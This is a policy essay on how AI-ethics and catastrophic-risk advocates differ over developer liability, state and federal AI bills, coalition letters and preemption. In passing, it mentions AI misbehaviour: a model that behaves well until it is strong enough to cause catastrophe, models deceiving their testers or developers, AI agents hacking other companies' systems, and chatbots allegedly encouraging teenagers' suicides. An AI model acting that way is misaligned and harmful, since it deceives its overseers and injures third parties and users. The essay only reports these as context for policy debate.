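The largest harms also leave no one to sue, and perhaps no courts. Weil designed his proposal to address this problem, but it works only if a smaller accident happens first. Many catastrophic-risk advocates fear a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed in causing a catastrophe, and such a model might never cause the smaller accident that triggers the payment.

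Compulsory insurance would help with some of this, because a developer would pay premiums whether or not it had an accident. Weil's proposal, as Harvard (2026) summarised it for a talk, includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect the developer's safeguards and could charge careless companies more. But insurers would have to be willing to sell these policies, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business cover.

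Nuclear power is the usual precedent for mandatory insurance. American operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident caused more damage than that, they would all contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. In exchange, Congress capped the industry's liability. AI developers would probably ask for the same bargain, but a cap would bring back the problem that insurance was meant to solve, because developers would not have to pay for harm above it.

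Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about how much to expect from the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Weil is right about the incentive, and his approach suits dangers that produce many small accidents for each large one. For a danger that might give no warning, a rule that lets officials stop a release looks much safer than making the developer pay very large damages afterward.

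### The chatbot-death lawsuits

Families were already suing over individual deaths while scholars debated liability for disasters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

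The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for those about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* counts the case among the first signs that courts will treat AI systems as products.

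In a ruling of this kind, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether she would then have a case. Garcia never had to prove to a jury that the chatbot caused her son's death, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. No appeal court reviewed the decision, so other judges can choose whether to follow it.

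The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms of use. Seven more suits against the company followed in November.

These cases have probably done more than either camp's writing to make liability popular with politicians. But the lawyers who brought them came mainly from campaigns about social media and children, and the families' claims do not depend on any theory about discrimination or superintelligence.

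### SB 1047 and its successor

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, was the catastrophic-risk camp's first serious attempt to put liability into a statute. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

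People at the time disagreed about when the state could sue. In July 2024, Wiener insisted that the Attorney General could act only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs" (Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). He amended the bill a month later. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* described the key change as ending the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Since the amendment removed this power, Wiener's critics seem to have read the earlier text correctly.

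Under the bill's final version, the Attorney General could sue if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injured people gained no new right to sue. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53, and a court could have awarded damages as well. The bill also voided contracts in which developers passed this liability on to their customers, much as AI Now had wanted.

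Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. People closer to the ethics camp were less enthusiastic. Goldman quotes Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, who thought the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's positions but that the bill's wording reflected a misunderstanding of how people build models. He pointed out that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers may also train such models, and he considered their models indispensable to the scientific understanding and informed regulation of AI. When critics asked Wiener why he had ignored more immediate harms, he said that other bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes.

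Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. An AI ethics campaigner might have raised the same objection, though Newsom was also under heavy pressure from the industry.

Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report mostly repeated the policies he had vetoed but did not seriously discuss liability. Wiener ended one message about his next bill, SB 53, with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. According to his office, the bill imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, so people whom a developer injures have only the rights they had before.

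### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have moved the other way, especially since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. None of their proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers, and in some cases the businesses that use their systems | Harm from defective AI products |
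| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Developers and businesses that use AI | Foreseeable harm that they failed to prevent |
| Bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy, October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking, with criminal as well as civil liability |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Frontier developers | Unintended actions by their models against third parties |

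The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, came out of concern about chatbots and children. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill would settle in law that AI systems are products. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court over bad design, missing warnings or broken promises about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect without having to prove carelessness.

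The act also divides blame sensibly. A business that only used the system can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that misused or altered the system stays in the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* shows that anyone who "substantially modifies" a system counts as a developer, so a bank that retrained a model it bought to score loans could not pass every complaint to the seller.

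The act could serve both camps. Its definition of AI includes software that only assists with decisions, so it covers a program that ranks job applicants, although an applicant would have to persuade a court that the program's bias is a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a victim does not always have to produce a reasonable alternative design, which would help anyone injured by a frontier model that nobody knows how to make safer.

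The autumn's proposals are narrower. The bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act's liability rules also protect third parties, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called them ambitious.

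Hugging Face fits these drafts' description of a victim. A teenager who talks to a chatbot is a user, not a third party, so on a plain reading his family would gain little from the SAFE AI Act or Trahan's draft. A rejected job applicant is a third party, but the employer wanted the software to reject some applicants, so her lawyer would have to argue that bias made her rejection an "unintended" action.

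The White House also favors liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better. Hawley wants new rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Support for "liability" can therefore mean wanting to leave the law as it is, whereas AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates both want to change it and to have regulation as well.

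The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on subjects that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Liability shields

Some bills include liability shields, or "safe harbors," that reduce a company's legal exposure if it has followed a standard or published a plan.

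Liability shields vary in strength. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, has a weak one. When the state accuses a developer of failing to guard against discrimination, the court presumes that the developer took reasonable care if it met the law's requirements, but the state can try to prove otherwise. A stronger shield gives the company a full defence once it shows that it complied, and the strongest, immunity, ends the case.

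Supporters of a liability shield usually argue that companies will accept duties in return for certainty. Developers can plan if they know exactly what they must do, whereas the threat of unlimited claims for unforeseeable accidents may lead them to keep useful products off the market. But complying with a weak standard does little to prevent harm. If a developer can gain immunity by publishing a document, it has no financial reason to do anything safer than what the document describes.

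In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would have given AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. A developer would have been immune from many claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers or other professionals made when using its product. To qualify, it had to publish a model card and a specification of how it wanted the model to behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, said that his AI Futures Project had advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. One of his reservations was that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability. The exchange was rational for someone who thinks disclosure about frontier models is urgent, but a patient harmed because a doctor relied on a biased diagnostic tool might have been unable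 to recover damages from the developer.

In 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported it, Anthropic opposed it, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a catastrophic-risk group, said there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. The bill would have reversed Weil's scheme by making developers less liable for the worst accidents than for smaller ones.

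Catastrophic-risk advocates have judged liability shields by what they get in return and which harms are covered. Ethics groups have had less to gain from shields. They have long complained that AI companies escape responsibility for harm to ordinary people, and the documents companies offer in exchange for a shield seldom help a particular victim prove a case. Still, the presumption in Colorado's law shows that even a statute on the ethics groups' own subject can include a shield.

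### What each camp has been willing to drop

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates both nominally support developer liability, though a little less uniformly than they support audits or transparency. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability, and Gebru and her co-authors asked for accountability. Arnold and Toner included liability in their list of measures. The joint statement in Asterisk endorsed most of the other measures but omitted liability.

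The two camps only partly agree on how liability law should be designed. Both would benefit from a rule treating AI systems as products, strict liability for defects, and a right to see the developer's records. The AI LEAD Act includes the first two. Compulsory insurance and damages for near-catastrophes would do almost nothing for a rejected job applicant, and disparate-impact claims would not address engineered viruses. One statute could contain all these measures because they do not conflict, but nobody has drafted such a statute.

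The two camps agree only weakly on making liability a priority, because neither has consistently insisted on even its own version of it. Encode sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53, which did not include liability. AB 1018, the ethics camp's counterpart in California, left enforcement to public officials even in its stronger 2025 form, so people wronged by the software could not have sued under it.

Legislators can force such concessions, but advocates decide what to ask for in their own letters. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and several consumer and democracy groups told Senate leaders what they regarded as the minimum for a federal law. They asked for binding standards, independent audits and respect for stronger state laws. They also said whistleblowers and children's chatbots deserved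 attention, but they did not mention liability.

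## How much overlap appears in research papers and signature lists?

Whether a joint letter or a bill's long list of supporters shows agreement between the two camps depends on who is on it. The letter that 20 organisations sent to Senate leaders in September 2026 appears to show a broad alliance, since Public Citizen and Common Sense Media signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute, but the other signatories matter too. Research papers provide different evidence, because they show which problems each field works on when nobody is asking for a signature.

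### What 3,550 papers have in common

In March 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no such conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier survey and added 1,397 from the websites of selected laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025.

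The researchers worked from titles and abstracts. They first used software to pick out the words that separate the two fields. Terms such as "injustice", "recourse" and "facial recognition" appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" in safety papers. They then listed the risks each field studies, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One researcher went through all the abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels.

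That author labelled the papers twice, first using only the labels for each paper's own field and then using the labels for both fields. The second labelling shows where the fields overlap. For example, if an ethics paper about jailbreaks gets a label written for safety papers, the two fields share that problem.

Both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain and about secrecy over training data. Both distrust the benchmarks that companies use to advertise their models, because the test questions may have leaked into the training data or may measure the wrong thing. They also criticize weak governance, including missing standards and poor coordination of rules between countries. These concerns are close to Arnold and Toner's list of common ground, which began with skilled regulators and better measurement.

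Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. When a lender's software refuses a loan, an ethics researcher asks whether the applicant can understand the reason well enough to contest it. A safety researcher would rather look inside a model before its release for signs that it is deceiving its testers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh saw a similar split over governance, which ethics papers mainly treat as a way to assign liability and safety papers treat more as a way to keep systems reliable.

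This distinction helps explain why the camps design the same measure differently, but it is only a tendency. For example, the Californian groups that campaigned for AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, asked first for companies to test their software before using it on the public, and Gabriel Weil's plan to make developers pay after a near-catastrophe comes from the catastrophic-risk side.

The fields also differ in who takes part in research. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, but the safety papers almost never use this method. This difference is also behind the disputes over whether a tenants' group should qualify as a tester or an auditor.

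### How far to trust the comparison

The study is useful for seeing what each camp researches, but less useful for judging which laws either would support. Abstracts seldom have room for policy recommendations, which usually come at the end of a paper. The ethics sample also leaves out law journals and other places where people argue about liability or audits in detail.

Only one person assigned the labels, so nobody can check how often a second reader would have agreed. Shuffling the order of the papers and labels reduced the risk of bias. But a label such as "lack of interpretability" is broad, and a reader looking for common ground could apply it generously.

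They also excluded blog posts because these rarely have usable bibliographic data. This could distort the result in either direction, since blogs contain some of the rudest exchanges between the camps and some of the most direct attempts at agreement.

The safety papers do not all come from the catastrophic-risk camp. Their sources include Google Research and Meta, and the most common group of risks concerns badly specified systems, including models that fit their training data too closely. An engineer can study these problems without any view on extinction. So some of the overlap on benchmarks and reproducibility is probably between ethics research and ordinary machine-learning research.

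The two sets of papers have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. According to the study, however, AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same, so the trend may not reflect closer views.

Shared topics also don't mean that people work together. Roytburg and Miller therefore studied co-authorship, which they argue shows engagement more directly than citation does. Most of the co-authorships they counted stayed within one category, so the two fields seem to be working on related problems, but mostly separately.

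### A rule for sorting organisations

Organisations are harder to classify than papers, and any count depends heavily on how they are classified. Here, an organisation belongs to a camp only if it says that camp's concern is its main purpose. For the ethics camp, this includes harm from technology similar to AI and the misuse of personal data. All other organisations, including unions, children's charities, consumer groups and companies, belong to neither camp, even if they now spend much of their time on AI.

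The bills an organisation has backed don't count towards its classification, because sorting by bills would determine the overlap in advance. The rule is generous in admitting privacy groups older than the AI debate to the ethics camp, but strict in leaving out civil rights and workers' organisations that share most of the camp's aims.

Encode is the hardest group to classify. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to oppose a Californian plan to replace cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, a typical ethics cause. Its work has since moved towards frontier AI, and it counts here as a catastrophic-risk group. Counting it as an ethics group instead would change each total below by at most one.

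### Who registered support for SB 53 and AB 1018

California's legislature lists supporters at the end of its bill analyses. Lists from the same week are available for SB 53, the law on catastrophic risks, and AB 1018. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed SB 53's supporters for a hearing on 11 September, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified AB 1018's supporters on 8 September.

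The SB 53 list has 56 entries, but Encode appears three times under different names, which leaves 54 organisations. The AB 1018 list has 57. The table sorts both lists by the rule above and adds the letter to Senate leaders for comparison.

| Kind of organisation | SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, September 2025 | Letter to Senate leaders, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk camp | 14 | 0 | 8 |
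| AI ethics camp, including privacy groups | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Children, young people, families and education | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trade unions | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Companies and investors | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Other causes, or unclear | 13 | 38 | 9 |
| Total | 54 | 57 | 20 |

A few classifications are uncertain. For instance, Secure AI Future and AI Policy Tracker may belong with the catastrophic-risk groups on the SB 53 list. Most of the 38 "other" supporters of AB 1018 work on civil rights, housing, consumer protection, criminal justice or legal aid.

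Seven organisations supported both bills:

- the California Federation of Labor Unions
- SEIU California, a union of service workers
- Common Sense Media, which works on children and media
- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power
- Tech Oversight, a critic of large technology companies, which used slightly different names on the two lists
- TechEquity Action, which works on the harm that the technology industry does to workers and tenants
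- Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance

By the sorting rule, the last two belong to the ethics camp and the other five belong to neither camp. An eighth organisation, Transparency Coalition.ai, was on the SB 53 list and on the AB 1018 list that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed in April, but by July it was no longer on the AB 1018 list.

No catastrophic-risk group appears among AB 1018's supporters in April or September, or in the July list from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). None signed the joint letter for the bill either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a digital-rights group, counted 48 organisations behind that letter. The catastrophic-risk groups took no recorded position for or against the bill.

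This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because most supporters of SB 53 did not back AB 1018 either. Seven names drawn at random from the 54 would include no catastrophic-risk group about one time in ten. Many of the 14 are small research organisations, such as Redwood Research and Apart Research, with no obvious expertise in tenant screening.

The sponsors' positions are more revealing. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help to draft it, so they follow the legislature closely and know how to register a position. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018, the bill on discrimination, and both also supported SB 53, the bill on catastrophic risk. Of SB 53's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action supported AB 1018, but Encode and the Secure AI Project, the two from the catastrophic-risk camp, did not.

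The sponsors may have been absent because AB 1018 had little relevance to frontier models, especially after amendments of 5 September removed generative AI from the bill. But they had already been absent in April and July.

The lists also record support for bills whose text kept changing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 after its late amendments. AB 1018's author paused the bill on 12 September to allow more talks with the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). The version that returned in August 2026 was much narrower, so the 2025 lists are weak evidence of who would have backed it.

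### When a supporter has its own reasons

The University of California supported SB 53 and opposed AB 1018, probably because of how the bills would affect the university rather than because it put preventing catastrophes ahead of preventing discrimination. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, to be placed within the university if possible. AB 1018 would have cost the university's health system an estimated $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

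Anthropic also supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, the company argued that the bill would legally require what it and several rivals were already doing, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. Anthropic belongs to neither group of advocates, so its support is not evidence that the two groups agree, even if its argument for the bill is good.

Thirteen days after the SB 53 hearing, 23 organisations wrote to Governor Newsom to ask him to sign the bill. Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group, headed the list. The signatories described their years of work on the damage social media had done to children, and argued that the same companies should not get a second chance to surprise the public. They did not dwell on bioweapons or escaped models. Encode and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, were the only catastrophic-risk groups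 among them. Most of the others worked on children, education or online harm.

Many allies of the campaign for SB 53 had fought social media companies. They wanted a bill about catastrophes because it would force large technology companies to disclose their plans. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons.

### Three demands to the Senate

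On 16 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for three things in any federal law:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluation of advanced models, and of how companies develop them, should be mandatory.
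3. Federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

All three fit demands that ethics groups have made. AI Now's complaint about companies assessing themselves is almost the same as the case for the first two, and the third would protect state laws on discrimination. But the signatories applied their standards only to advanced AI and justified them by citing catastrophic and possibly existential risks. They did not mention discrimination, surveillance or working conditions.

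Eight of the 20 organisations come from the catastrophic-risk camp: the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control and the Secure AI Project. The other 12 belong to neither camp:

- Consumer protection and corporate power: Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project.
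- Children and families: Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies.
- Democracy: Common Cause and Issue One.
- Veterans: CommonDefense.us.

The individual signatories make the letter look even more like a catastrophic-risk document. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

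The AI Now Institute, EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology did not sign. Their absence is poor evidence that they disagreed with the claim about existential risk or were hostile to the other camp. AI Now, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology are also missing from the 2025 lists of supporters for AB 1018, a bill about discrimination by software, even though that is their own cause. EPIC did support AB 1018, so its absence here is slightly stronger evidence, but it might have lacked time to review the text, or nobody might have asked it to sign.

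The 12 organisations from neither camp signed a stronger claim than SB 53's allies had made a year earlier. A group that promotes marriage and family life told the Senate that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Either that worry has spread well beyond the people who first raised it, or some signatories cared mainly about the demands and less about the reasons given for them.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

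The best evidence for an alliance that includes the ethics camp is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. The Future of Life Institute's own copy, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is marked New Orleans, 26–28 January. According to Dawn (2026), the institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", around the time of publication, aimed at voters in five states.

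The declaration sets out 33 principles under five headings. Some come directly from catastrophic-risk advocates, including a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others concern monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, personal data and the labelling of AI-generated material. The declaration also calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and for developers to be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. It does not call for whistleblower protection, a researcher safe harbor or a duty to report incidents.

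None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias either, and none names surveillance or addresses the conditions of the people who label training data. Signatories could apply the principles on liberty and privacy to some of these problems, but little in the list bears directly on a case such as a rejected job applicant's.

Several organisations from or near the ethics camp signed anyway, including TechEquity, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Tech Justice Law. They signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, and Darío Maestro, the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, signed as individuals. AI Now, EPIC, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology are not on the list of organisations.

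These names are evidence that parts of the ethics camp will sign a document alongside people who want to ban superintelligence. Signing carried some risk for them, since many of their colleagues regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. But the agreement resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, in which groups share a platform and state their own priorities without working through their differences. A document with 33 principles can include almost everyone's priorities without requiring anyone to say which they would give up first.

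The number of signatories adds little evidence of overlap. Anyone can endorse the declaration online, and the list of more than 200 organisations contains duplicates, a travel website and a school. The individuals include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and a 12-year-old boy worried about the future of humanity.

### What a signature is worth

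A signature shows that an organisation was willing to support a text publicly alongside the other signatories, which can mean a lot when the association is awkward. It doesn't show that the organisation agrees with every line. Project Liberty Institute, for example, endorsed the declaration "in strong support of its animating vision" but added that some of the liability provisions would need more work. Other signatories may have had similar reservations without writing them down.

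Signing also takes far less work than sponsoring a bill, which can involve months of drafting, meetings and amendments. The support of AB 1018's sponsors for SB 53 therefore shows goodwill but does not prove that they worked to pass it.

A missing name is even harder to interpret. The organisation may have objected to the text, or its staff may have been too busy to review it before the deadline. Some charities also limit how much they lobby. Organisers tend to ask people they already know, so a list of signatures partly reflects their contacts. Repeated absences across several documents are better evidence than a single one, because bad timing is unlikely to explain them all.

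### Are consumer and children's groups the real allies?

The catastrophic-risk camp may have found its partners mostly among consumer and children's groups, and people may mistake this for peace with the ethics camp. The letter to the Senate fits this reading exactly, with 12 partners from outside the two camps and none from ethics. The letter to Newsom fits it well, as does the 2025 whistleblower letter, most of whose signers came from neither camp.

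SB 53's registered supporters fit this reading less well. Unions backed the bill, and so did TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy, the kind of organisation that would be expected to stay away if the reading were right. The declaration is another exception. The reading also fails for individual researchers, since people from both camps signed the 2024 letter on researcher protection and co-wrote the later proposal on flaw disclosure.

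Consumer groups also share some of the ethics camp's concerns. Counting state branches, six of the 12 outside organisations that signed the Senate letter had supported AB 1018 the year before: Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Economic Security, Public Citizen and Tech Oversight. None of the eight catastrophic-risk groups had. Only Economic Security and Tech Oversight appear on all four lists (those for the two Californian bills, the Senate letter and the declaration), and neither belongs to either camp.

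The reading is therefore mostly right about national organisations, but it leaves out that the camps often have allies in common, even where they don't sign in support of each other. These allies could add a demand about discrimination to a campaign about frontier AI. Consumer Reports or Public Citizen would have the standing to insist on it, but they did not do so in the September letter.

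## Would either camp give up the other's laws to win its own?

A group can sign another camp's letter without giving anything up. Congress could force a harder choice through preemption, the overriding of state or local law by a higher level of government. One bill could set the safety rules that catastrophic-risk advocates want for frontier models and also cancel state laws on biased software, personal data or children's chatbots. A catastrophic-risk group that accepted this trade would win its own rules by sacrificing laws the ethics camp wants. Refusing would mean turning down something it badly wanted, which is much better evidence of agreement in priority than a signature.

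How much either camp would have to give up depends on whether the federal rules are a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which forbids it. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders asked for a floor, but most of the earlier proposals would have set some kind of ceiling.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal rules in return |
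|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws written specifically for AI | Ten years | Almost none |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but federal lawyers would challenge state laws in court | No limit | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier developers |
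| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Permanent | Similar rules, plus emergency powers to halt a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | A regulator that could block dangerous models |

### The moratorium and the executive order

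House Republicans put the moratorium into a large budget bill. Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation* reported that the campaign group Demand Progress organised the opposition. Senators then tried a less direct version, which would have required states to comply with the ten-year freeze to get certain federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

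More than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, asked senators to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025), warned that it would "extinguish states' ongoing debates". In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Senator Ed Markey, who had written the AI Civil Rights Act bill, urged Congress to protect the whole country instead of stopping states from acting. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, from the catastrophic-risk side, also campaigned against the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

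The moratorium was easy to refuse because it would have cancelled state laws on frontier models along with other state AI laws, without giving either camp a federal law.

A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national policy (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

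The order called for that bill to spare state laws on children's safety but made no such exception for laws on discrimination, and it criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Such a bill could satisfy some of the children's groups that have become the catastrophic-risk camp's main partners, while overriding the ethics camp's laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

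### A tempting offer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the first serious bargain in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, copied some of SB 53's disclosure duties almost word for word, but also let a federal agency set minimum standards for what companies publish. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI-testing office, $100 million a year and the power to license auditors.

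The draft also reversed some of the ways California's legislators had weakened incident reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have had to report critical safety incidents even if nobody had been hurt, but a model deceiving its developer would no longer have counted as one.

In exchange, states would have lost for three years their power to regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI, and laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights law, would have stayed in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document in which Trahan's office named the laws at stake: California's law on training-data summaries, part of its watermarking law, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

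The ethics camp might have lost much more, depending on how courts distinguished development from use. Suppose a state bans lending models that turn down Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. The rule appears to regulate use, but the company that built the model could probably comply only by retraining it, and the draft counted training as development.

In a similar case, federal law prevented California from regulating slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the ban in effect regulated the slaughterhouses. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected judges to treat AI laws the same way. He thought the draft would almost certainly override some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions and the milder law that replaced Colorado's discrimination statute, and that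 it might also override many state laws on children's chatbots. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper read the text more narrowly and expected the chatbot laws to survive.

### Who refused it

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter with more than 130 signatories, reached Congress on 18 June. The signatories included the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, Access Now and TechEquity, as well as large unions and dozens of children's and arts groups. Only the Alliance for Secure AI was clearly from the catastrophic-risk camp.

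The letter combined both camps' examples in one argument. If a state bars a company's AI from helping someone build a bioweapon, or from denying loans on the basis of race, the company has to change how it trains the model. Almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour could therefore count as a rule about development. The signatories also worried that a state attorney general with a small budget might abandon a good case rather than spend years arguing over a definition.

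State politicians of both parties also objected. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the state legislators who asked Congress to drop the clause. One Massachusetts senator feared for his state's data privacy laws.

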